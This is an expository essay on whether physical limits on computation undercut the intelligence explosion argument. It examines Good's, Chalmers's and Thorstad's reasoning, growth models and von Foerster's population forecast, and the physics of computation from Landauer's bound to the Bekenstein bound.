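# Physical limits on computation and the speed of intelligence growth

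## The intelligence explosion argument and the objection from physics

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines take over the work of improving machines, and machine intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level as a result. Proponents argue that each improved machine would be better at designing its successor, so each advance would help produce the next. Sceptics raise several objections, and a common one comes from physics. A computer draws energy, gives off heat, takes up space and needs time to send signals between its parts. The laws of nature limit all of these, so computing power cannot grow for ever. Sceptics conclude that the intelligence that runs on it cannot either.

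Leading supporters of the argument accept that physics sets limits. They and their critics disagree about what those limits imply, which depends on how much growth the argument requires and how fast.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, a forecast that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later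 quoted in *Technological Singularity*.

The date was wrong, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. A more important problem is that Good's premises imply only a sequence of machines, each better than the one before, and such a sequence can keep rising without ever passing a certain level. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, for example, never reaches 2. If each improvement were only half as large as the one before, people might not fall far behind. The argument needs a further premise about the size of the improvements.

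### Chalmers's version and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument with that premise in the open. He distinguished three levels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

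1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each step includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to proceed. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thought that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

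For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, which people could eventually emulate, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argued that most methods of building software leave room for improvement once they work. For the third, he used Good's reasoning. He imagined a chain that starts with AI₀, the human or machine that creates the first AI+. AI₀ builds AI₁, AI₁ builds AI₂, and each system is more intelligent than its maker by at least some fixed amount. The chain depends on an assumption he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

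Suppose AI₁ is δ times as intelligent as its maker. By the proportionality thesis, it can design a system at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and if each new system does the same, intelligence grows by a factor of at least δⁿ after n generations. With gains of 10 percent a generation (δ = 1.1), 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. Chalmers doubted that the thesis would hold forever, but the argument only needs it to hold for enough generations to reach AI++.

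Chalmers also listed ways the argument might fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence not far above the human level. More intelligent systems may not be better designers. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10 percent gain leads to 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Those gains would compound to about 21 percent however many generations followed, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a version of this objection, arguing that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers pointed out that his definitions already require every step to be at least a fixed size. That answers the formal objection but leaves open whether real machines would manage steps of that size.

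The evidence for the thesis is thin. Chalmers's main example is Alan Turing, who was a better designer than the average person by a relatively small amount, yet designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (David Thorstad, 2024) objects that the example comes from a single moment at the start of computing, before the easy discoveries had been used up. It also objects that the example substitutes design ability for intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right. One case from the 1930s and 1940s cannot show that proportionality would hold across 49 generations of machines. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the thesis, and he regretted that none of them had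 concentrated on it.

His fallback argument was that even if machines soon came close to the best possible algorithms, they could still run faster and in greater numbers. A being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us by any ordinary standard. This argument avoids the worry about design ability, but it relies much more on hardware, so it is more vulnerable to the limits of physics than the main argument.

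The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers noted that if it succeeds on one scale, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold improvement counts as one step, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. He therefore restricted the argument to scales that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well.

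### Kinds of growth

The proportionality thesis describes growth per generation of machines, but not growth per year. Much of the dispute is about the yearly rate, and the arguments use four mathematical patterns.

| Kind of growth | What happens | Example, starting from 1 | Relative growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The level rises by the same amount each year | 1, 2, 3, 4 in successive years; 11 after ten years | Falls |
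| Exponential | The level rises by the same percentage each year | 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years; 1,024 after ten years | Constant |
| Hyperbolic | The percentage itself rises with the level | First doubling in a year, second in six months, third in three months; infinite after two years | Rises |
| Logistic | Growth is nearly exponential at first and levels off near a ceiling | With a ceiling of 1,000: about 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years; 506 after ten years, 999 after twenty | Falls, though hardly at all at first |

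If x is the present level and g is a constant, the rate of increase is g for linear growth, gx for exponential growth, gx² for the simplest hyperbolic growth, and gx(1 − x/K) for logistic growth with a ceiling K.

"Accelerating" can refer to absolute or relative growth. Absolute growth is the difference between two levels, and relative growth is that difference as a share of the starting level. A rise from 1 to 2 is the same absolute growth as a rise from 2 to 3, and the same relative growth as a rise from 2 to 4. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, because each year adds more than the last while the relative rate stays constant. Hyperbolic growth accelerates in both senses. Logistic growth accelerates in absolute terms until the level reaches half the ceiling, but its relative rate falls from the start. Thorstad notes that "growth rate" usually means the relative rate.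 In that usage, a slowdown is a fall in the relative rate, so a quantity can slow down while its yearly gains are still increasing.

Whether exponential growth amounts to an explosion depends on the rate. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. He says most writers on the subject have had something faster in mind. Thorstad's example of hyperbolic growth is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

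Growth easily becomes hyperbolic once faster machines do the designing. In an example from Chalmers, each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last and twice as fast, and needs two years of its own working time to build the next. The first generation takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. This series adds up to four years, so there would be infinitely many generations within that time.

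No physical quantity can become infinite in finite time, as Chalmers points out, so an infinity in a growth model is a sign that the model has left something out. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and got an infinite number of people by 2026. According to the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Economic models of AI research can also produce infinities. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from a standard growth equation in which software quality becomes infinite in finite time if research pays off well enough. They assume that software can only become so good, so they add a ceiling to the model.

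### Effective compute

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so forecasters often track compute instead, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into something, usually training an AI model. Compute is an imperfect guide to progress because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less calculation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that the usual correction is to measure effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the calculation, effective compute triples without any new chips.

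These quantities grow so much that people count them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and six are a factor of a million. Multiplying two factors means adding their OOMs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms contributed more than 4 OOMs (roughly 22,000 times) to effective compute over ten years, while physical compute rose by 7 OOMs. The total is more than 11 OOMs in a decade, or slightly more than a factor of ten each year. Davidson and Houlden also use the round figure of tenfold a year, so they count three years of progress at the recent pace as a thousandfold increase.

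The software part of such estimates is very uncertain. The published figures that Epoch AI collected for yearly efficiency gains in pre-training, the main phase of training a model, range from about 1.1 times to 300 times. Some of what looks like progress in software may also come from having more hardware to run it on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind present language models, with an older design, the LSTM. By Epoch AI's account, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at one small scale of training and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger.

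The division into two factors is important for the objection from physics because limits on energy, heat and the speed of signals apply directly to physical compute but are much less informative about how well software can use it.

### Five reasons for doubt, and the one from physics

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow as fast, and for as long, as an explosion requires. First, the claim that it will is extraordinary, so those who make it carry the burden of proof. Second, good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs that the US regulator approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Third, bottlenecks slow the whole process. Speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit makes it only ten times faster. Fourth, physical constraints, including finite resources as well as the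 laws of physics, close off routes to further growth. Fifth, returns are sublinear. Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains on measures such as chess ratings.

The objection from physics concerns only the physical constraints. The other constraints could hold even in a universe with unlimited energy and no limit on how fast signals travel. Physical constraints are also unusual because some of them can be calculated. Thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of heat that certain computer operations must release, whereas nobody can derive from first principles how hard the next good idea will be to find.

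Thorstad says that his reasons leave defenders of an intelligence explosion with a case to make, but he does not claim that any of them makes an explosion physically impossible. Chalmers considers physical limits at two points. The first is a possible upper limit on intelligence, and he answers that there is little reason to think humans are close to it. The second is a shortage of resources such as energy, which he counts among the defeaters. He concedes that such shortages stop most feedback loops in nature, but expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. He gives no figures for either answer.

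Two questions remain. Do the laws of physics cap machine intelligence, or do they slow its growth? And would a cap vastly higher than human intelligence matter to the argument?

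## A ceiling and a slowdown are different claims

A sceptic who says that physics limits machine intelligence may mean that intelligence can never pass a certain level, or that its growth will soon slow. These claims need different evidence, and they weaken the argument for an intelligence explosion in different ways. They are easy to confuse because familiar cases of growth often involve both. Bacteria in a dish, for example, multiply more slowly as their food runs out, and then they stop.

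### Two definitions and four cases

Let I(t) be the level of machine intelligence at time t, on whatever scale the argument uses, and let the present be t = 0.

- **Ceiling:** there is some level K such that I(t) ≤ K at every future time, however distant.
- **Slowdown:** by a stated date T, the relative growth rate r is lower than it is now, so r(T) < r(0).

Someone who claims there is a ceiling has to say how high it is, but doesn't have to give a date. A predicted slowdown needs a date, even if no level is specified, because almost everyone would agree that growth will slow at some point in the next billion years.

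The four patterns below all start at 1. They cover every combination of the two claims, with the date for the slowdown set at ten years.

| Pattern | Ceiling? | Slowdown within ten years? | Growth in the tenth year | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year until it reaches a million, then stops | Yes | No | 100% | 1,024 |
| Logarithmic growth, 1 + log₂(1 + t) | No | Yes | 3% | 4.5 |
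| Yearly gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on | Yes | Yes | 0.05% | 1.999 |
| Doubles every year for ever | No | No | 100% | 1,024 |

Logarithmic growth keeps slowing but has no ceiling. It eventually passes every level, but it takes about 6 × 10²⁹ years to reach 100, vastly longer than the age of the universe. Proving that intelligence has no ceiling would therefore not show that an explosion is possible on any timescale people care about.

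The two patterns that double every year are identical for nineteen years, although only one has a ceiling. Rapid growth today is therefore not evidence against a ceiling, nor is a ceiling evidence that growth is about to slow.

A ceiling does force a slowdown eventually, because a quantity with a ceiling cannot keep growing at its present rate forever. If growth never falls below its present rate r, compounded continuously, the quantity rises from its present level I(0) to the ceiling K within ln(K/I(0))/r years, so growth must slow by then. The ratio K/I(0) is the headroom. For something that doubles every year, headroom of a thousand allows about ten years of growth at the present rate, a million allows about twenty, and 10³⁰ allows about a hundred. Growth may slow much earlier for other reasons.

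### Thorstad's argument from physical constraints

Thorstad's argument from physical constraints is a few paragraphs long, and its conclusion is a slowdown. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Rapid growth in nature often comes to a halt because it meets physical constraints.
2. Any workable way of improving AI will eventually meet such constraints, and they will not be easy to overcome.
3. It may be possible to get round some of them with new resources or methods, but finding these takes time. Growth will slow in the meantime, and perhaps afterwards too.
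4. So there is good reason to expect the growth of machine intelligence to slow.

His main illustration is the approaching end of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

The steps are plausible, but "eventually" does not specify when growth would slow, and an explosion does not require endless growth. Thorstad cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two defenders of the idea, whose minimum target is a machine 100 to 1,000 times more intelligent than a human. Suppose that physical constraints had no effect until machines were a billion times more intelligent than people. Every step would still be true, but growth would slow only after the explosion had happened.

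The argument counts against an explosion only if constraints will greatly reduce growth before machines are far above the human level. A defender could support this premise by showing either that the ceiling is near, so that even growth at the present rate would soon reach it, or that constraints take effect far below the ceiling, for example because people cannot build power stations fast enough.

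Thorstad comes closest to arguing for a slowdown in a separate discussion of bottlenecks. Better hardware requires mining, new factories, new equipment and more energy, and he thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. That seems right, and it doesn't depend on any ceiling. But it depends on how quickly industry can expand, which we can't work out from the laws of physics alone.

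The size of the slowdown also matters, because the same slowdown could refute one version of the hypothesis but not another. If growth in machine intelligence fell from tenfold a year to a doubling every year, a thousandfold increase would take ten years instead of three. Ten years is too slow for what Bostrom calls a "fast" takeoff, which happens within minutes, hours or days, but it is well within the decades that Chalmers allows for the step from AI+ to superintelligence.

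This is only one of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt, and he does not use any of them to rule an explosion out. He also stresses that the hypothesis requires fast growth to continue through many orders of magnitude, which gives constraints many chances to interfere. The argument works as a reason to ask proponents for evidence that growth can last that long, but it is much weaker as a forecast because it includes no estimate of where the constraints lie.

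### An argument that puts the limit near human level

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supplies the premise that Thorstad leaves open. The writer, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, observes that nothing grows exponentially forever and rightly asks when AI's growth will flatten. The writer concedes that a limit would come too late if it applied only once AI had used up the resources of the universe, but argues that growth will flatten around the level of human knowledge, to within about one order of magnitude.

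The writer first cites Moore's law, quoting a former chief executive of Intel who said in 2015 that the doubling time had lengthened from two years to nearly two and a half. The writer infers that processing power won't grow fast beyond that of the human brain.

This inference has three problems. With a doubling time of two and a half years, a thousandfold increase takes 25 years instead of 20, which is a fairly mild slowdown, not a ceiling. The writer also declines to guess when computers will match the brain's processing power, and so gives no reason why the slowdown should begin at that point rather than well above it. Finally, Moore's law is not the only source of growth in computing power, because people can also buy more chips. Doubling every two years adds about 1.5 OOMs in a decade, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate that physical compute rose by 7 OOMs in ten years. Spending cannot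 rise at that pace indefinitely either, but that constraint is separate from the end of Moore's law.

The post adds four other constraints: the efficiency of algorithms, the supply of training data, the slowness of real experiments and the unpredictability of the world. The writer argues that a single constraint is enough to prevent exponential growth. This is true in the long run, but it doesn't tell us at what level growth slows. The writer nevertheless concludes that there is a ceiling, at roughly the level of a very intelligent person who could remember all human knowledge.

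In the comments, the writer conceded that the limit on algorithms was the weakest part of the case. The brain runs on about 12 watts while AI companies use whole server farms, so large gains in efficiency must be possible somewhere. One commenter agreed that growth would follow an S-shaped curve but expected it to level off far above the human level. He noted that neurons fire only 1 to 100 times a second, far slower than computers, and that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal. Both accept a ceiling and an eventual slowdown, but they disagree about how much growth is possible before then.

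### The forecast of an infinite population

World population shows how a slowdown can arrive without a ceiling being the cause. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, made the forecast of infinite population that Thorstad uses as a warning against extending fast growth into the future. They began with the standard equation for a population of N individuals:

dN/dt = aN

Here a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. That assumption gives logistic growth, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

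Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed the opposite for humans. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards, and a may rise with N. They assumed that a is proportional to N^(1/k), where k is a constant to be found from the data. The equation then has the solution

N = C/(t₀ − t)^k

where C is another constant and t₀ is the date at which the population becomes infinite.

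They fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had k = 0.99, C = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87 (13 November 2026), plus or minus 5.5 years. The typical error was about 7 percent. Since k is almost exactly 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left before t₀, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

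Von Foerster and colleagues chose the date with some humour. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out that it is von Foerster's 115th birthday, and that *Time* magazine reported soon after publication that he did not really believe in an infinite population. The forecast also applied only if the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Still, they emphasised how well the formula worked, calculating that Napoleon could have used it to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. They also ran it backwards and found that the population would have been a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The formula fitted two thousand years of history closely but gave absurd results when extended far enough in either direction.

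For a while the population stayed ahead of the forecast. The formula gives 1.5 billion people for 1900 and 3.6 billion for 1975, and the actual figures were about 1.6 billion and 4 billion. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says that it began to fall behind around 1993. The two accounts differ by about a year, but both put the turning point in the early to middle 1990s.

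After that the gap grew. For the start of 2026, the formula gives about 205 billion people, while the United Nations estimate is 8.3 billion, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* reports.

### Why population growth slowed

The slowdown began long before the population fell behind the curve. The Slovenian news report *'Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026'* cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who told *Popular Science* that the growth rate reached its historical high in the early 1960s. That was just after the forecast came out. Another estimate puts the peak at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and the rate has roughly halved since. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3 percent a year, which the world as a whole had never reached.

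So for roughly 25 years, the total population appeared to match the forecast, even though the relative growth rate was already falling. The number of people added each year also kept rising, from an average of about 32 million between 1900 and 1975 to an average of about 84 million between 1975 and 2026.

The main cause was a fall in births. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population had grown so fast because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because parents were having more of them. As child deaths fell, families chose to have fewer children, and contraception and the move to cities reinforced the change. Frank Swiaczny, a German population researcher quoted in Rhein-Zeitung, says the average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 today. The population is still growing mainly because large generations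 born earlier are now having children.

If hunger or overcrowding had stopped the growth, deaths would have risen, but Swiaczny says life expectancy is still increasing in much of the world. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for the birth rate to fall by about half, to a little over two children per family, and IBTimes UK puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level.

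Population growth began to slow when there were fewer than 4 billion people. Experts cited by Rhein-Zeitung believe that the Earth could feed 10.3 billion under the best conditions, though not under present ones. On that estimate, the population still had room to more than double, and the true ceiling may be much higher, since it depends on how people produce and consume food. Arguments about AI often assume far more room than this, by many orders of magnitude. But the amount of room had little to do with the slowdown, because families did not have fewer children in response to a limit on how many people the planet could hold.

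The United Nations now expects the world population to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall. This peak would not be a ceiling in the sense defined above, because no physical law prevents a larger population. If birth rates rose again, the population could pass 10.3 billion.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Population growth slowed without reaching its limit, and sceptics can make a strong argument that the growth of machine intelligence might do the same. Proponents sometimes answer the objection from physics by saying that the limits are very far away. That is a good answer to someone who claims that intelligence is close to its ceiling, but it doesn't answer someone who expects growth to slow for another reason.

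The case also weakens one of the better arguments on the other side. In the comments on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, one reader argues that hyperbolic growth in the world economy is among the more robust patterns in history, so its continuing would not be extraordinary. Von Foerster could have made the same argument about population in 1960, with two thousand years of data to support it. Tiroler Tageszeitung quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who says the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as timeless laws. A growth curve predicts reliably only if the process that produced the growth continues, and a good fit to past data does not show that it will.

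A reply in the same thread, apparently from Thorstad himself, also argues that if acceleration ends too early, the result is something like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a complete break in history. The population has grown about eightfold from 1804 to the present, which is slightly less than one order of magnitude. Loosemore and Goertzel's minimum is two to three orders of magnitude.

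The comparison gives much less support to the objection from physics. Population growth slowed because parents chose to have fewer children, and nobody could have worked out the date from the laws of nature. Machines have no equivalent of that choice, so a sceptic who expects AI growth to slow in the same way has to explain what would slow it.

The slowdown in population growth may be a poor guide to AI. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the old pattern as a loop in which more people produced more technology, and more technology supported more people. The loop broke when growing wealth stopped leading to faster population growth. He suggests that AI could restore it by turning money directly into researchers, which would replace the link that failed. But his suggestion depends on how quickly money can buy more machine researchers, which need chips and electricity that people or machines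 must first produce.

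## What the laws of physics forbid

Physics limits how little heat a computer can give off when it erases information, how many operations it can perform each second, how much it can store, and how quickly its parts can exchange signals. A few constants of nature are enough to calculate several of these limits. People cite the heat limit most often, and it also has the largest exception.

### The heat from erasing a bit

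Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the limit on heat in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961). He modeled a one-bit memory as a particle in a landscape with two valleys separated by a hill. The memory holds 0 when the particle is in the left valley and 1 when it is in the right. Resetting the memory to 1 means getting the particle into the right valley, wherever it started.

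Anyone who knows where the particle is can reset it to the right without losing any energy. They leave it alone if it is already there, and otherwise push it over the hill and recover the energy as it rolls down the other side. But a computer normally applies the same procedure whatever the data, and Landauer showed that no single frictionless push works from both starting points. The laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, and such a push run backwards would take one starting state to two different destinations, which mechanics rules out. A procedure with friction can easily reset the particle from either side, but friction produces heat.

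The minimum heat follows from entropy. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

1. Before the reset, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. W is 2, and the entropy is k ln 2.
2. After the reset, the bit is certainly 1. W is 1, and the entropy is zero.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
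4. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing heat of at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule therefore pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

The derivation assumes the data are random. If the bits are partly predictable, a procedure designed for them can release less heat. The derivation also assumes that the physical states representing 0 and 1 have equal entropy, although Landauer expected similar conclusions without that assumption. He added that his reasoning did not guarantee that any device could reach the minimum.

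Cooling the computer does not reduce the minimum total heat released into the room. At 3 kelvin the bound is a hundred times lower than at 300 kelvin, but a refrigerator needs at least 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin into a room at 300 kelvin, so at least 100 joules reach the room for every joule the computer releases.

Any step that loses information must likewise release a minimum amount of heat. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possibilities for what the inputs were. If the inputs are random and the gate keeps no copy of them, it loses about 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 kT of heat. A NOT gate loses no information, because its output always reveals its input. Seth Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that this minimum applies only to operations that lose information,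 and not to every logical operation, as the mathematician John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s when he proposed that each must dissipate kT ln 2.

### Testing the bound

Erasing one bit releases so little heat that nobody tested Landauer's principle directly for about fifty years. A team in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full.

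The team made Landauer's two valleys with a laser beam that jumped between two points about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second. Each point attracted a silica bead in water. To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the valleys from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. Then they moved the water cell so that the flow dragged the bead towards the 0 side, and raised the barrier again. They used the same procedure whichever side the bead started on, repeated it a few hundred times at each setting, and calculated the heat from the force on the bead and its movement.

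Slower erasures released less heat on average. Bérut and colleagues extrapolated to an infinitely slow erasure and got 0.72 kT, close to the predicted kT ln 2 (0.693 kT), with an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT on each measurement. In some runs the bead released less heat than the bound, or even absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules pushed it in the direction the erasure required. Landauer's bound applies to the average, so these runs don't contradict it.

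In that experiment, the bead sometimes ended up on the wrong side, so the team based its main result only on the runs that succeeded. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem with a barrier of 13 kT. They simulated the valleys in software. A camera located a fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer applied the electric force that real valleys would have exerted at that position. Full erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work.

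They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without tilting the landscape towards either side. The particle could finish in either valley, so the procedure did not reduce the number of possible states. It took 0.05 kT of energy, again plus or minus 0.03. This control is at least as informative as the main result, because it shows that the energy use comes from merging two states into one, not from moving the barrier.

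Faster erasure takes more energy. Jun and colleagues found that the excess over the minimum was proportional to 1/τ, where τ is how long the erasure takes. By their fit, an erasure lasting about 15 seconds used 2.1 kT, three times the minimum, while one lasting ten times as long used 0.85 kT. Their particle took roughly 15 seconds to drift from one valley to the other, so a smaller memory could be much faster with the same excess. But theorists have since derived the same 1/τ pattern in general, and no device reaches the minimum exactly in a finite time.

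*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes a later experiment with valleys of unequal shape, the case that Landauer had set aside. In 2016 another group tested tiny magnets, which are closer to real computer memory, and measured 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, 44 percent above the minimum.

A minority of physicists and philosophers still reject Landauer's principle, some because they think its derivation is circular. Measurements on beads cannot settle that question, but they do show the predicted energy use in the kind of system Landauer described. They show much less about practical computers, because both teams counted only the energy exchanged with the bead and left out the energy used by the laser or electrodes, the camera and the computer that ran the experiment.

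### Computing without erasing

A computer that never loses information has no minimum heat per step. Every gate in such a machine must be reversible, meaning that its output determines its input. A standard example is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, leaves the first two alone, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and nothing is lost because the gate keeps both inputs. Combinations of Toffoli gates can perform any logical calculation.

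Landauer saw in 1961 that gates could be made reversible in this way, but he thought the resulting machine would not be useful. It would fill up with leftover bits from intermediate results, and erasing them would dissipate the energy that reversibility was meant to save.

Bennett's *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) showed how a machine can remove its records of intermediate steps without using the energy that erasing them would require. The machine produced the records by known steps from a known input, so it can run the calculation forwards, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the calculation backwards. This removes the records one by one, leaving only the input and the answer. The minimum energy needed to erase the answer later depends on the number of bits in it, however many steps the calculation took. Landauer came to agree, and his 1991 article, *Information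 is Physical*, opens by stating that computing has no unavoidable energy use per step.

Reversible computing has costs of its own:

- **Speed.** Running backwards roughly doubles the number of steps. Each step must also be slow, since even a reversible operation gives off heat when it happens quickly. In the control experiment of Jun and colleagues, a 15-second cycle cost about 1.5 kT although it erased nothing.
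- **Hardware.** If the heat per step is proportional to speed, a device that runs ten times slower uses a hundredth of the power. The same power supply can then run a hundred times as many devices, which together do ten times as much work. The gain is real, but it takes a hundred times the equipment and is useful only for tasks that many devices can share.
- **Memory.** Until the backward run begins, the machine has to store its records. Landauer estimated that the extra storage would be comparable to the number of steps in the program.
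- **Errors.** Noise flips bits at random, and random errors, unlike Bennett's records, cannot be removed by running backwards. Lloyd gives the minimum cost of discarding them as kT ln 2 per error. If one operation in a million goes wrong, the unavoidable heat is about a millionth of what it would be if every operation erased a bit.

Reversible computing has worked on a small scale. Lloyd reported in 2000 that reversible electronic circuits already gave off considerably less heat than conventional ones. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing any information, and lost much less energy than kT ln 2. But the processors that AI companies use in 2026 still run on irreversible logic, so Landauer's bound applies to them for now.

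### Operations per second

A different limit applies to speed, and reversible computers do not escape it. In quantum mechanics, a system needs time to change from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 makes a change of this kind. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that the change takes at least

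t = h/4E

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

The proof takes only a few lines. A quantum state is a combination of parts with different energies Eₙ, and each part has a weight pₙ. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−2πiEₙt/h)

and the two states are orthogonal when S(t) = 0. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this inequality to each part gives

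Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

One joule of energy allows at most about 6 × 10³³ flips a second between two states. For a long sequence of different states, the maximum is half that. This bound depends on a system's average energy. An older bound depends on the spread of its energy, and Levitin and Toffoli (2009) note in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* that the two bounds agree when the spread equals the average. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total rate, because each processor gets only a share of the energy and runs more slowly.

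The machine only has to contain this energy, and a perfect reversible computer could in principle reuse the same joule indefinitely. Landauer's bound, by contrast, applies to energy that becomes heat. The theorem limits state changes, and applying it to computing is less secure than the theorem itself. Some later theoretical work describes quantum computers that would need arbitrarily little energy for each elementary step.

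Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He divided the total energy in a piece of matter, E = mc², by Planck's constant, which gives 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics accused him of misreading the uncertainty principle. But the Margolus–Levitin theorem gives a figure only four times higher.

### Storage and signal delay

Jacob Bekenstein's bound (1981) limits how much information fits into a given space. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

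2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. A kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere could hold no more than about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Bekenstein reached this result by imagining an object falling into a black hole. The object's entropy can no longer be observed from outside, while the black hole's entropy, which depends on its surface area, increases. If the object held too much entropy for its size and energy, the total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics. The argument was informal, and physicists disputed the exact form of the bound until Horacio Casini used quantum field theory to prove a precise version in 2008.

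No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. A signal therefore needs at least a third of a nanosecond to cross a machine 10 centimetres wide, and about 43 milliseconds to cross one as wide as the Earth. This delay limits computations in which each step needs a result from the far side of the machine. The 10-centimetre machine can take at most about three billion such steps a second. The delay doesn't limit the total number of operations, because distant parts can work on separate problems.

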